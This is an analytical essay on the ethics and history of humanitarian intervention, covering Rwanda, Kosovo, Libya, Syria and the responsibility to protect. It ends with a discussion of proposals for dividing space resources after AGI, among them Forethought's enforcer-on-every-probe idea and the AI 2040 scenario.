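The Rwandan genocide bears this out. The UN already had about 2,500 troops in Rwanda, with the government's consent, when Hutu extremists began killing the Tutsi minority on 7 April 1994. The killers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers that day, and Belgium withdrew its troops. Two weeks later the Security Council cut the force to about 270. Rwanda held a council seat at the time, so a diplomat from the government organising the genocide attended the discussions.

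In Rwanda in 1994, the killers murdered at least 500,000 people in about a hundred days, and many estimates are nearer 800,000. No permanent member of the Security Council threatened to veto a rescue, so the UN Charter was not the obstacle. American officials avoided the word "genocide" for weeks because they feared it would oblige them to act, although the Genocide Convention did not require them to send troops. A Tutsi-led rebel army ended the genocide in July by winning the civil war.

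Roméo Dallaire, the UN commander in Rwanda, believed that 5,000 well-equipped soldiers could have prevented most of the killing. In *The Limits of Humanitarian Intervention* (2001), the American political scientist Alan Kuperman argued that the killing was too fast for that. He calculated that an American force sent as soon as Washington could have known it was genocide would have saved about 125,000 Tutsi, which still makes the failure to send one terrible.

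### Kosovo, 1999

In Kosovo, by contrast, outside powers were willing to fight but could not get the council's approval. Kosovo was a mostly ethnic Albanian province of Serbia, which was then part of Yugoslavia. Serbian forces had been fighting Albanian guerrillas and driving civilians from their villages. Russia and China would have vetoed an authorisation, so NATO, the American-led military alliance, did not ask for one. It bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days from 24 March 1999.

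At first the bombing made matters worse for the people it was meant to help. Yugoslav forces expelled about 850,000 Albanians and killed thousands more while NATO's aircraft stayed high enough to avoid being hit. Human Rights Watch counted about 500 civilians killed by the bombs. Yugoslavia gave in that June, and almost all the refugees returned within weeks. Albanian reprisals then drove out much of Kosovo's Serb and Roma population, though NATO troops were now in charge.

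An independent commission, set up at the suggestion of Sweden's prime minister, called the Kosovo war "illegal but legitimate" in its 2000 report. The Security Council had not approved the war, but the commission considered it legitimate because diplomacy had failed and the war freed most of Kosovo's people from long oppression. The legal scholar Thomas Franck later compared such cases to mitigation in criminal law. In 1884 an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating a cabin boy. The conviction kept the law against murder intact, although the sailors served only six months.

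But a criminal court has authority over both the accused and the sentence, whereas NATO governments largely judged their own case after Kosovo. The Group of 77, which represents most developing countries, rejected "the so-called right of humanitarian intervention" in April 2000. To many of these countries, the case for letting a powerful alliance intervene without the Security Council's approval looked too much like the anti-slavery arguments Europeans had used to justify conquering Africa.

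### The responsibility to protect

Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, asked governments how they would respond to another Rwanda or Srebrenica if they considered intervention an unacceptable attack on sovereignty. The UN's *About the Responsibility to Protect* describes how Canada then set up the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty, which reported at the end of 2001. The report's main idea came from the Sudanese diplomat Francis Deng, who had described sovereignty as a responsibility. A state must protect its own people, and if it cannot or will not, other states acquire a residual responsibility to do so.

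The commission set six conditions for using force. World leaders endorsed the general idea at a UN summit in 2005 but kept only some of the conditions.

| Condition (2001) | What the commission meant | The 2005 UN text |
|---|---|---|
| Just cause | Large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing, under way or imminent | Genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity |
| Right authority | The Security Council first, with the General Assembly or regional bodies as fallbacks | The Security Council |
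| Right intention | The main purpose is to stop the suffering | Not mentioned |
| Last resort | Peaceful measures have failed or plainly would | Peaceful means are inadequate |
| Proportional means | The least force that will protect people | Not mentioned |
| Reasonable prospects | Success is likely enough, and force will not do more harm than inaction | Not mentioned |

The commission deliberately ruled out invasion as a response to ordinary oppression, such as systematic racial discrimination or the jailing of opponents, though it held that these would justify sanctions. It did allow invasion where a state let huge numbers of people die through neglect. The 2005 text leaves out such cases unless the neglect amounts to one of the four crimes.

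The summit's wording also did not oblige any government to act. Governments said they were "prepared to take collective action" through the council "on a case-by-case basis" once a state was manifestly failing to protect its people. Under the agreement, NATO would still have needed the council's approval to bomb Yugoslavia, and the council could still have ignored Rwanda. The agreement did make it harder for a government to claim that a massacre was its own affair.

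African states had gone further among themselves. The African Union's founding treaty, adopted in 2000, lets the organisation intervene in a member state over war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity, so every member has consented in advance to such intervention. In December 2015 the union's security council approved a force of 5,000 for Burundi. But Burundi's government threatened to treat the force as an invader, and the other heads of state dropped the plan within weeks.

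### Libya and Resolution 1973

In February 2011 people in eastern Libya rose against Muammar Qaddafi, who had ruled for 41 years. Rebels took Benghazi and other cities, but by mid-March Qaddafi's army was closing in on Benghazi, and he had promised to hunt the rebels house by house. The Arab League asked for a no-fly zone.

On 17 March the Security Council adopted Resolution 1973, which authorised states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians under threat of attack but ruled out a foreign occupation force. Ten members voted in favour and none against, while Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained (UN, 2011). France's foreign minister warned that there might be only hours left. China said it had not vetoed the resolution because it respected the wishes of the Arab League and the African Union.

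Russia's ambassador complained that nobody had explained who would enforce the resolution or what the operation's limits were. He was right to raise this, because the resolution did not demand that Qaddafi leave office, but Britain and Lebanon declared in the same meeting that his government had lost its legitimacy. Even Germany, which refused to take part, thought he had to give up power immediately.

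French aircraft stopped the army outside Benghazi on 19 March, and NATO soon took over the campaign. In April the leaders of the United States, Britain and France wrote that their mandate was not to remove Qaddafi by force, but that they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power. The bombing lasted seven months and ended after rebels captured and killed him in October.

Defenders and critics of President Barack Obama's administration disagree about who turned a rescue into a war for regime change. Derek Chollet and Ben Fishman, who had worked on Libya for Obama, blame Qaddafi. *Who Lost Libya* (Chollet and Fishman, 2015) describes American envoys meeting Qaddafi's representatives in Tunis in July 2011 to offer him a way out. But his representatives blamed the uprising on foreign agents and al-Qaeda, and complained that Washington should have been on their side.

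Kuperman's reply, printed with their article, relies on earlier dates. Obama declared on 3 March that Qaddafi must go. According to a retired American admiral, Charles Kubic, Qaddafi's commanders offered a ceasefire and withdrawal to the outskirts of the cities, and Washington ended the talks on 22 March, three days into the bombing. Qaddafi accepted an African Union ceasefire plan on 10 April. The rebels rejected it because it left him in office, and NATO kept supporting them.

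Kuperman is more convincing on the ceasefire offer. Qaddafi might have broken a ceasefire, as he had broken others, but NATO could then have resumed bombing. By refusing to test the offer, NATO also lost the chance to learn whether protecting civilians required overthrowing him. Shadi Hamid answers in *Everyone says the Libya intervention was a failure. They’re wrong* that critics never explain how civilians could have been safe while Qaddafi was making war on them. A monitored truce might have protected them, though the monitors would have needed protection too.

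### Did the intervention save lives?

Kuperman's 2013 Belfer Center brief, *Lessons from Libya*, argues that NATO's intervention made the war about six times as long and at least seven times as deadly. When NATO intervened, about 1,000 people had died and the rebels were retreating towards Egypt. Kuperman thinks that without the intervention, the war would have ended within about six weeks of starting. It lasted until October 2011 and killed at least 7,000 more people.

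These figures depend on Kuperman's claim that Qaddafi was about to win without a massacre. Kuperman points out that Qaddafi's troops had committed no bloodbath in the towns they had already retaken. In Misurata, a city of 400,000, fighting killed 257 people in seven weeks, and only 30 of the 949 wounded were women or children. He reads this as a sign that the army was aiming at fighters. It does suggest that soldiers were not firing at random, but it doesn't show whether the wounded men were rebels or unarmed.

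In *Don't Blame NATO for Libya*, published in The National Interest, Christopher Fettweis, another political scientist, accepts that the army had mostly targeted rebels but expects that Qaddafi would have had more time for revenge once his survival was no longer at stake. Benghazi was the centre of the revolt, and by some reports nearly 12,000 of its defenders had completed a few days of basic training. Fettweis thinks they could have fought a long battle and then a guerrilla war. A guerrilla war killing 200 people a month would have taken just under three years to cause the 7,000 deaths that Kuperman attributes to NATO.

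Hamid uses Syria to show what Libya might have become without intervention. He counts about 8,000 deaths in Libya's 2011 war and 4,500 in the civil war that began in 2014, compared with more than 400,000 in Syria by the time he wrote. Syria had over three times as many people, but its death rate was still almost ten times higher. However, Syria doesn't show what happens when other countries stay out, because Iran, Russia, Turkey, the Gulf states and the United States all sent weapons or troops, and their support for both sides helped keep the war going.

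British politicians had the same argument in 2016. A parliamentary committee found that the government had taken Qaddafi's threats at face value on poor evidence. The Daily Monitor's *British government defends its role in Libya campaign* reports the government's reply, which insisted that it had "undoubtedly" saved lives and denied pursuing regime change. H. A. Hellyer, writing in The National's *The imperfect nature of the UK's Libya report*, thought the committee had badly underestimated Qaddafi. But "undoubtedly" is too strong, because no one can be certain that a massacre would have happened without the intervention. Obama told his defence secretary that his own decision was "51–49", which seems a fairer measure of what anyone knew in March 2011.

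The aftermath is much less disputed. Victorious rebels carried out reprisal killings and expelled some 30,000 people, most of them Black, from the town of Tawergha. Tuareg soldiers who had served Qaddafi went home to Mali and started a rebellion, which Islamist groups then took over. Libya split between rival governments in 2014. Hamid blames the countries that lost interest after 2011, and wishes they had sent trainers or peacekeepers. Fettweis doubts this would have worked. NATO would have needed 130,000 to 150,000 troops under the usual rule of one soldier for every 40 or 50 inhabitants. Libya did not want foreign troops, and Resolution 1973 had ruled out an occupation.

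The rescue of Benghazi may still have been right, but its defenders cannot easily appeal to the 2001 commission's condition of reasonable prospects, because nobody had a workable plan for governing Libya afterwards.

### Syria and the state of the doctrine in 2026

Syria's government was already shooting protesters while NATO was bombing Libya. In October 2011 Russia and China vetoed a resolution condemning the crackdown, and Russia's ambassador cited Libya as a reason. An analyst quoted in Common Dreams (2013) thought both countries felt deceived over Libya and were unlikely to approve another humanitarian intervention soon. Russia probably had other reasons too, since Syria was an ally that bought Russian weapons and hosted a Russian naval base. But NATO's intervention in Libya had given Russia an argument that many neutral countries found persuasive.

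In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, perhaps more than 1,000. The British government claimed a right to strike Syria without the Security Council's approval if there was convincing evidence of extreme suffering, if there was no practical alternative, and if the strike used no more force than necessary. The House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against joining an attack, and Obama accepted a Russian plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. Britain used the same legal argument in 2018, when it joined American and French air strikes after another chemical attack. Few other governments accept this argument. Syrian rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, after a war that had killed more than half a million people.

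The doctrine has survived at the UN mainly as a set of policies for preventing atrocities. Global Issues' *Responsibility to Protect* (2025) quotes Secretary-General António Guterres calling it "an unfulfilled promise" on its twentieth anniversary. The UN's *Responsibility to Protect Begins at Home, Speakers Tell General Assembly* reports that most speakers at the Assembly's annual debate in July 2026 supported the doctrine and talked largely about early warning, fair courts and national prevention. Rwanda's delegate said the problem was now a lack of early action, not of warnings.

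Myanmar's delegate told the assembly that more than 8,000 people had died and 3.7 million had fled their homes since the army seized power in 2021, and he called for a binding resolution under Chapter VII. China and Russia, which have close ties to Myanmar's generals, can each veto such a resolution. Civilian casualties were also mounting in northern Ethiopia by October 2026, about two weeks after large-scale fighting resumed there, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Atrocity Alert No. 497* (2026).

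France and Mexico have asked the permanent members of the UN Security Council to stop using the veto in cases of mass atrocity, and 118 states now support this. The commitment would be voluntary, and Russia, China and the United States, which cast nearly all the vetoes, have long withheld their support.

### How bad must the abuse be?

Walzer sets a high threshold for humanitarian intervention. He thinks outsiders must normally presume that a government, even an undemocratic one, fits its people's history and culture to some degree. The presumption fails when a government massacres or enslaves people, because it makes no sense to speak of a community governing itself while part of it is killing the rest. Outsiders may then intervene in response to acts that "shock the moral conscience of mankind", if they have a reasonable chance of success. By mankind he means ordinary people, not their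 political leaders.

The philosopher David Luban objected in 1980 that this protects too many tyrants. He argued that a government that tortures its opponents and lets its poor starve has no better claim to represent its people just because it stops short of massacre. Luban would permit intervention to secure basic rights to safety and subsistence, as long as it did not do too much harm to people. Walzer can answer that most wars would fail this condition, and that a lower threshold would give strong states many more occasions to start them.

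A harder problem for Walzer is that consciences differ, as they have over heresy, slavery and abortion. A threshold based on the number of victims does not settle who counts as a victim. In practice, the four crimes in the 2005 text avoid this problem by covering only acts that nearly every government condemns, at least in public.

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls also asked how far liberal countries should tolerate those that are not liberal, and answered that they should tolerate "decent" peoples. A decent people does not attack others. It respects a short list of human rights, including security, subsistence, freedom from slavery and some liberty of conscience. Its legal system follows an idea of the common good, and officials must consult every group and answer its objections. But it need not be a democracy, and it may reserve high office for members of one religion. His imaginary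 example, Kazanistan, reserves office in this way but lets minorities practise their own faiths.

Rawls wanted liberal countries to treat decent peoples as equals, and not to use force, sanctions or even subsidies to make them more liberal. "Outlaw" states, which violate the short list of human rights, have no such protection. In a footnote he imagines a society like the Aztecs that threatens no neighbour but keeps slaves and sacrifices some of them. He would try sanctions first, and allow force if they failed and the abuses were grave enough. Vitoria had reached almost the same conclusion about the same example.

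The main objection is that Rawls tolerates governments at the expense of the people under them. Kok-Chor Tan, a political philosopher, pointed out that liberals would not let their own state treat its citizens in the ways Rawls tolerates in other states. A woman in Kazanistan who is barred from becoming a judge because of her religion gains nothing from her government's equal standing abroad, and in Rawls's terms her human rights have not been violated.

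Rawls could reply that she has more protection than this suggests. He requires decent peoples to allow emigration, and even to help people who want to leave, because these peoples do not grant equal religious liberty. Foreign citizens and churches remain free to criticise her government. He also hoped that decent peoples would reform sooner if outsiders treated them with respect, although he gave little evidence for this. His case against using force on her behalf is strong, since a war would probably harm her more than the discrimination does. His case against any official pressure is much weaker, because measures such as cutting a subsidy do not kill people, and he seems not to have separated the two cases.

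### Selectivity, abuse and moral hazard

States that intervene in one country almost always ignore similar abuses elsewhere. In 2011 critics asked why the West was bombing Libya but not helping protesters in Bahrain, whose government hosted an American naval base. The Point describes an exchange in which a defender of the intervention, Ian Williams, complained that such objections avoided the question of whether to let Libyans die. He was right that failing to rescue one group is no reason to abandon another. But selectivity exposes hypocrisy and also weakens deterrence. Rulers protected by a permanent member of the Security Council learn that the rule does not apply to them, so it deters only rulers without such protection. The United States has repeatedly vetoed resolutions demanding a ceasefire in Gaza, as Russia vetoed resolutions on Syria.

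Weak states worry more about abuse. At the 2026 debate, Cuba's delegate complained that nobody had established who decides when the responsibility to protect applies, and accused the doctrine's supporters of using humanitarian aims as a pretext for regime change. In 2022, President Vladimir Putin had used a clearly false humanitarian pretext when he claimed that Russia was invading Ukraine to stop a genocide of Russian speakers. Ukraine took Russia to the International Court of Justice, which ordered a halt to the invasion, but Russia continued it.

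The usual reply, which Grotius gave, is that a right does not disappear because some people abuse it. Putin also claimed self-defence, and nobody concludes that countries should lose their right to defend themselves. The legal scholar Ryan Goodman argued in 2006 that humanitarian pretexts might restrain aggressors, because a leader who has justified a war as a rescue finds it harder to escalate than one who has told the public that the nation's survival is at stake. Russia's conduct in Ukraine gives some reason to doubt this theory. A better safeguard is to require a decision by states that do not stand to gain, which is roughly what the Security Council provides when it works, though it often does nothing.

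Kuperman's main objection is moral hazard, the tendency of people to take more risks when someone else will bear the consequences. If a small group expects foreign help once its government starts killing civilians, it may attack the government to provoke such killings. Hashim Thaçi, a leader of the Kosovo guerrillas, later admitted that the guerrillas had known their attacks would bring reprisals against civilians. Kuperman also believes that NATO's campaign in Libya encouraged Syrian protesters to take up arms in mid-2011, and that the escalation increased the rate of killing there tenfold.

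The hope of foreign intervention can encourage rebellion even if, as a common reply holds, interventions are too rare for anyone to count on. Suppose, for illustration, that rebel leaders would gain 100 from victory and lose 20 from defeat. If they have a 10 percent chance of winning alone, rebellion has an expected value of 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 20, or −8, so they don't fight. If the hope of foreign help raises that chance to 20 percent, the expected value rises to 4, and they fight. Four in five such rebellions would still fail, and the leaders' calculation does not include the harm to civilians from reprisals.

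Alex Bellamy and Paul Williams, who study peacekeeping and atrocities, replied in 2012 that the evidence does not fit the theory, because they found no rise in rebellions or mass atrocities to match the spread of the responsibility to protect. Most people who take up arms have more immediate reasons, as Syrians did when soldiers fired on their demonstrations. Kosovo shows that the danger is real but does not show that it is common.

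Kuperman accepts some interventions, but he thinks outsiders should avoid helping rebels unless the state is already targeting noncombatants. That condition would have allowed intervention in Rwanda, and he thinks it would have ruled it out in Libya. But applying it requires reliable information within days, which the governments debating Benghazi did not have. It also requires waiting until a government has begun to kill civilians, and in Rwanda much of the killing was over within the first few weeks.

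## Proposals for dividing a post-AGI future

In 2011 French aircraft reached Benghazi two days after the Security Council's vote, but a fleet sent to stop a massacre in another galaxy would take millions of years to arrive. Some writers on artificial intelligence take such problems seriously because they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans do, to make settling other stars practical. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* points out that nearly all usable resources lie outside the solar system, so choices about who owns them are "decisions about almost everything that will ever happen".

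Several recent proposals would give each group its own share of space and hold everyone to a few common rules. But one group may abhor what another does with its share, a difficulty familiar to the negotiators of the Peace of Westphalia in 1648.

### Different galaxies for different moral views

In *Convergence and Compromise*, written for Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill doubt that people will ever agree on what makes a future good, even with superintelligent advisers. They compare moral reflection to two people walking from the same spot, who will still be close after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. Someone who values pleasure and someone who values satisfied desires both want to cure diseases today, but they may want very different things once they can redesign minds.

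Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore put more hope in trade. Suppose most people want a good life by ordinary standards, while a minority are total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of happiness. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted, because the majority would have little use for the other galaxies.

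Groups can also share the same resources if their views are "resource-compatible", meaning that one use of those resources would almost fully satisfy both. For example, if one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could create a society of people who are both blissful and wise. Suppose each group owns half of all resources. If they use their shares separately, each gets 50 percent of the value it would get from devoting everything to its own ideal. Both gain by merging if each thinks the mixed society is 90 percent as good as its ideal, but they do better apart if each thinks it is only 40 percent as good.

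The essay offers less hope for views that are linear in resources, meaning that twice as many galaxies are always twice as good. People who hold two such views have little to offer each other if each view has exact and different requirements. Similar views can be the hardest to reconcile. Two people who both value worship but follow different gods may gain less from trading with each other than either would from trading with an environmentalist. This makes the Reformation a less encouraging precedent, since Catholics and Lutherans wanted the same bishoprics and often the same buildings.

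Threats could undo the gains from trade. In the essay's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so she threatens to mistreat many of them unless he hands over resources. Whether he complies or refuses, Bob ends up with a worse world than if Alice had never existed. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and so lose resources to people who are more willing to make them.

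Even rare threats could matter a great deal. Suppose people spend 1 percent of all resources on carrying out threats and the rest on happiness, and that on some moral view each unit spent on threats is 100 times as bad as a unit spent on happiness is good. The bad (1.00) then outweighs the good (0.99), so on that view an empty universe would have been slightly better. Moorhouse and MacAskill sort moral views by how likely the future is to be "mostly great" on each view, meaning that it achieves most of the value it could have had.

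| Kind of moral view | Prospects if people carry out some threats | Prospects if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Value has a ceiling, and bad things do not count much more than good ones | Good | Good |
| Value has a ceiling, but bad things count far more | Poor | Good |
| Value has a ceiling, and good and bad have separate tallies | Poor, with a total of zero or less | Good |
| Value has no ceiling, and bad things do not count much more than good ones | Uncertain | Poor, unless the view combines well with others |
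| Value has no ceiling, and bad things count far more | Poor | Poor |

Moorhouse and MacAskill admit they have not studied threats closely. Little public writing on the subject exists, partly because discussing threats may encourage people to make them. They are also unsure whether rival groups would all accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or whether such a system would last.

Ordinary politics could do similar damage. If a majority makes the rules for everyone, even a vague distaste may lead it to ban things that a minority values enormously. The timing of a bargain also matters, because people who mostly want comfort and security are easy to satisfy while they lack those things. Once they are very rich, they may start wanting more galaxies for their own sake.

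### Nozick's framework and Carlsmith's boundaries

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a similar arrangement on Earth in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He named people as different as Ludwig Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the baseball player Yogi Berra, and doubted that any one society could be best for all of them. He proposed a framework in which people may found communities or join any that will accept them, and nobody may impose a vision of the good life on others. The communities could be as strict as their members liked.

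Nozick reached this through a thought experiment in which you can create any world you like, but its inhabitants can also create worlds and move to them. If you design a world where everyone serves you, the others will leave for a copy of it without you. The only stable worlds are those whose members cannot imagine a better one that would also last. Nobody can exploit anyone in a stable world, because anyone can leave without losing anything.

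Nozick knew that real communities differ from this model, because they interfere with each other and some keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. He worried about children, who need to learn what else exists even if their parents don't want them to. He therefore kept a central authority to settle disputes between communities and enforce the right to leave. He also believed a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery, so his framework is more permissive than some of the recent proposals. It cannot accommodate people he called imperialistic utopians, who want to force everyone into one pattern, a description that fits most of the rulers who signed the Peace of Augsburg.

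The philosopher Joe Carlsmith extends a similar attitude to AI systems in *Being Nicer than Clippy* (2024). "Clippy" is an imaginary AI that kills everyone to turn the world into paperclips. Carlsmith argues that people should object mainly to the killing and stealing. If a woman makes paperclips in her own backyard, her neighbours may find her hobby pointless, but they should not seize her yard to put it to better use. He thinks the same respect for boundaries should shape how humans treat peaceful AIs with unfamiliar values, and that giving such AIs a stake in civilisation is both decent and prudent.

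This is a good argument for leaving people alone with what they already own. It is less useful for dividing unclaimed galaxies, because nobody owns any part of them until someone draws the boundaries. It is also strongest when the thing in the woman's backyard is a mere object, like a paperclip. If she were creating conscious beings there and tormenting them, the dispute would be about those beings, who have boundaries of their own.

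*Liberalism Forever* (2026) offers a broader defence of liberal institutions. It tests the classic arguments for markets and democracy against far-future conditions and finds that most still hold and some grow stronger. It also argues that writers on the long-term future have neglected economics, political science and law.

### AI 2040's tradable claims on space

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, contains one of the most concrete plans for dividing space. The project's forecasters, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, present the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team moved the division of the galaxies to an epilogue and a supplement to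 avoid putting off policymakers in Washington.

In the epilogue, people receive claims on space resources, which they can trade for assets on Earth. Universal Rights, including rules against slavery and torture, apply no matter who owns the territory. The commenter UmamiCuboid estimates each person's expected share at one ten-billionth of all reachable resources, or about two galaxies, based on a common estimate of 20 billion reachable galaxies.

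*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to letting people sell their claims. It argues that a thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, and could keep a mind running about a thousand times as long. The poor would therefore die much sooner than the rich because of how wealth was distributed when AGI arrived. The post compares the plan with Russia's privatisation in the 1990s, when ordinary people received shares in state companies and sold them cheaply, and a few men gained control. It suggests banning sales, or allocating only the nearest thousand light-years at first and each more distant shell through a later process. The supplement itself raises the possibility of releasing 10 percent of resources at once, 10 percent after a century and 10 percent after a millennium.

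UmamiCuboid has the opposite worry. With so many claims on the market, all the money on Earth might buy only a small minority of them. Wealth would then concentrate less, but people with alarming plans would also keep their galaxies. Anyone who abhors an owner's plans could still try to buy him out peacefully, as Parliament bought out the slave owners in 1833. But an owner who expects such offers has a reason to announce something vile, which brings back the problem of threats.

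All of this assumes that property law survives the arrival of superintelligence. *On owning galaxies* puts that assumption down to a lack of imagination.

### Would believers keep their faith forever?

UmamiCuboid also criticized the plan's moral rules, writing that laws like "no slavery, no torture" were "nowhere near sufficient" and not very well defined. The commenter doubted that it was wise to give large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and secular fanatics, and listed the world's Muslims, about a quarter of humanity, among the reasons for worry. This treats all Muslims as if they had the same plans, which is unfair to most of them.

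The complaint about definitions is stronger. The supplement concedes that a superintelligence might need to reflect for some time to define torture and slavery exactly, since nobody has settled what makes an experience bad for the being that has it. Another reader asked why the negotiators would not first ask AI to solve the rest of ethics if it could solve those problems. A co-author of the scenario replied that people probably should leave most such questions to AI at that stage, but agreed that making AI good at philosophy might be very difficult.

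A defender of the plan argued that people once fought constantly over religion, and that an agreement to live and let live had worked better than most other deals. In the defender's view, the alternative was an all-out struggle to control what everyone in the future believes. The defender thought the plan could also include exit rights, though a rule against brainwashing would be harder to write. The defender also doubted that dogmatic settlers would keep the same dogma for more than a few thousand years.

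Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI, asked what would stop believers from using AI to prevent such change. In his scenario, a person could tell an obedient AI to keep him faithful. Others would copy him to prove their own loyalty, and the practice would spread without anyone planning it. The defender expected this to affect only a small share of space, and suggested a universal rule against permanent commitments by people who do not understand what they are giving up. UmamiCuboid agreed with Dai and thought lock-in would be the norm, especially in faiths that discourage doubt.

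UmamiCuboid also disputed the historical claim, citing the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, which was terrible for Afghan women. The withdrawal is a fair example of how non-interference can harm an internal minority, but the twenty years of war before it had killed well over 100,000 people, so the example does not show that staying would have been better. The defender's claim is also too simple. Live-and-let-live worked well in Germany after 1648, under detailed rules and with outside powers watching. In France it lasted until the king felt strong enough to end it, and in the United States it left millions of people enslaved.

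Dai's question is harder to answer from history because no ruler has had the tool he describes. Louis XIV could take Protestant children from their parents, but he could not give every adult a tireless companion to steer them away from doubt. Outsiders would normally respect a believer's choice to ask for such a companion. That choice is harder to respect if he gives the same companion to his children before they can choose for themselves.

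### A nightwatchman on every probe

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (August 2026) addresses enforcement. The title refers to Nozick's nightwatchman state, a government that only protects people and property and enforces contracts. The paper argues that no such government could rule a galaxy from a distant capital. News of a conquest might take millions of years to reach the neighbours, who would then have little reason to spend resources on punishing it. A footnote cites the researcher Kevin Kohler's observation that past empires held together with communication delays of up to about three months, roughly the sailing time from England to Australia.

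Space may also favour defenders so strongly that nobody could conquer a settled star system. This would protect cruel communities as well as peaceful ones. Forethought lists three ways a single rogue system could harm everyone else or do something intolerable inside its borders.

- Settlers might burn up stars in a race to claim the most territory.
- Reckless people might set off a disaster that spreads at the speed of light, if physics allows one.
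- A cruel or misguided society might create suffering on a scale far beyond today's factory farms.

One proposed solution is to put a superintelligent enforcer on every probe before it leaves the solar system. The enforcer would stay more powerful than anyone in the colony, monitor the growth of industry and new AI systems, and stop prohibited acts before they happened. It would let a probe leave only if the probe carried a copy of the enforcer. Settlers could otherwise govern themselves as they wished.

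The enforcer could also make long-distance bargains possible. In one example, Earl on Earth agrees to run computers that produce pure pleasure, and in return Andy in the Andromeda galaxy agrees to run copies of Earl. From far away, both kinds of computer might look the same. If Andy cheated, Earl would keep his side of the bargain for two million years before finding out. A local enforcer could check Andy's computers directly.

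This requires extraordinary reliability. With a billion galaxies and a million settled systems in each, a one-in-a-trillion chance of failure per system would still produce about a thousand failures. Forethought therefore wants the expected number of failures, over all of space and time, to be far below one. If every enforcer had the same design, one hidden fault could affect them all at once. Using different designs would avoid this, but each new design brings another chance of a flaw.

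The authors also worry that a bad code could last forever, while one that is easy to amend would invite people to corrupt it. They want careful reflection before anyone settles the rules, and a way for legitimate voters to add prohibitions later, though they leave open who would vote. Surveillance might have to cover every large industrial site. The authors would probably oppose their own proposal if nobody could guarantee that the enforcer would stick to its narrow task.

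The watchman's narrow task also leaves people unprotected from many abuses. The code forbids "astronomical suffering", but a colony that enslaved a few million people might not reach that threshold. The code includes no right to leave, which Nozick's framework treated as essential. AI 2040's bans on slavery and torture are closer to a rights floor. A watchman could enforce a longer list of rules, such as these bans, if the settlers' home societies agreed on one. The AI 2040 supplement had already suggested on-board enforcers to protect property.

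One reader of *A nightwatchman on every probe* preferred to experiment inside the solar system first. People's resources could grow tenfold at a time, with a pause after each step to see what went wrong. That would allow about seven rounds before each person had a full share of the sun's energy. The idea is sensible, but some failures may appear only when communities are too far apart to correct each other.

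### Spain and Portugal divide the world

*Carving up the future*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a less flattering precedent than religious toleration, the division of the non-Christian world between Spain and Portugal. The two countries agreed on a dividing line within fifteen months of Columbus's return from the Caribbean in March 1493, and Brazilians speak Portuguese because of where it fell. Neither country had maps of the new lands when they agreed, and Columbus insisted until his death that he had reached Asia.

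The post argues that the first powers to control advanced AI may divide the future just as quickly and with just as little knowledge. It therefore proposes drafting principles now that hurried negotiators could borrow, starting with outcomes that almost everyone rejects, such as immortal sadistic dictators and minds designed to lie about whether they are suffering.

The Treaty of Tordesillas is a further warning because, like the Missouri Compromise of 1820, it settled a dispute over known land better than one over land not yet discovered or acquired. Its line ran 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands, but nobody could measure longitude well enough to find it. When Spain and Portugal both reached the spice islands of Southeast Asia, they had to negotiate a second line, in 1529. France and England never accepted the division, and Portuguese settlers in Brazil pushed far beyond it.

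The people already living in the Americas had no part in the agreement. A space treaty would likewise be negotiated without the people, and perhaps digital minds, who would later live under it. Its defenders might reply that the galaxies are empty, as far as anyone knows, but settlers would soon fill them. The partition is therefore a better comparison than Augsburg for how a deal might come about, while the religious settlements are more useful for understanding how hostile neighbours behave afterwards.

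### Mutual vulnerability and the cost of war

These proposals mention history mostly in passing, so any closer comparison must be inferred. The comparison gives different results for the periods before and after the settlers leave.

After 1648, Protestant princes could protect Protestants in Catholic lands partly because they could take reprisals against their own Catholic subjects. Forethought argues that strong defences could free star systems from the fear of reprisals. If so, peace between distant groups would be easier, since nobody could gain by attacking, though this peace is doubtful if attackers have the advantage in space. Strong defences would also make it harder to protect people inside each system, because outsiders would lose their leverage over its rulers. The groups would therefore need to agree on a minimum set of rights before departure, while they could still hurt or help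 each other.

War has usually been destructive enough to make compromise attractive, but the losses have to be large compared with what is at stake. In the earlier bargaining example, the less a war would waste, the narrower the range of borders that both groups preferred to fighting. A war that wrecked half the Earth's industry might leave nearly every galaxy untouched. For a group that cares mainly about the galaxies, the waste would be close to zero and the range would almost vanish. This makes a settlement harder for the people with the most ambitious plans. Most people care far more about surviving than about distant galaxies, which makes a settlement easier.

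Rapid growth adds Powell's commitment problem. In Alexander's example in Astral Codex Ten, one power grows by 150 percent a year and its rival by 100 percent. After ten years the first has grown about nine times as much as the second and could easily crush it. Gustavus Adolphus and Richelieu never had to plan for a shift that fast. The weaker side would have good reason to fight early, or to insist on enforcement that the stronger side could not later disable.

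### Beliefs that stop changing

Over several generations, most Mormons came to reject polygamy, and most European Christians stopped wanting to punish heresy. The defender of AI 2040 expects dogmatic settlers to soften over time in the same way. Moorhouse and MacAskill, writing for Forethought, are less confident in this precedent. They point out that American pressure preceded the Mormon change of doctrine, and that liberal values may have spread because they suited industrial economies. Such outside pressure and economic advantages might not exist after AGI.

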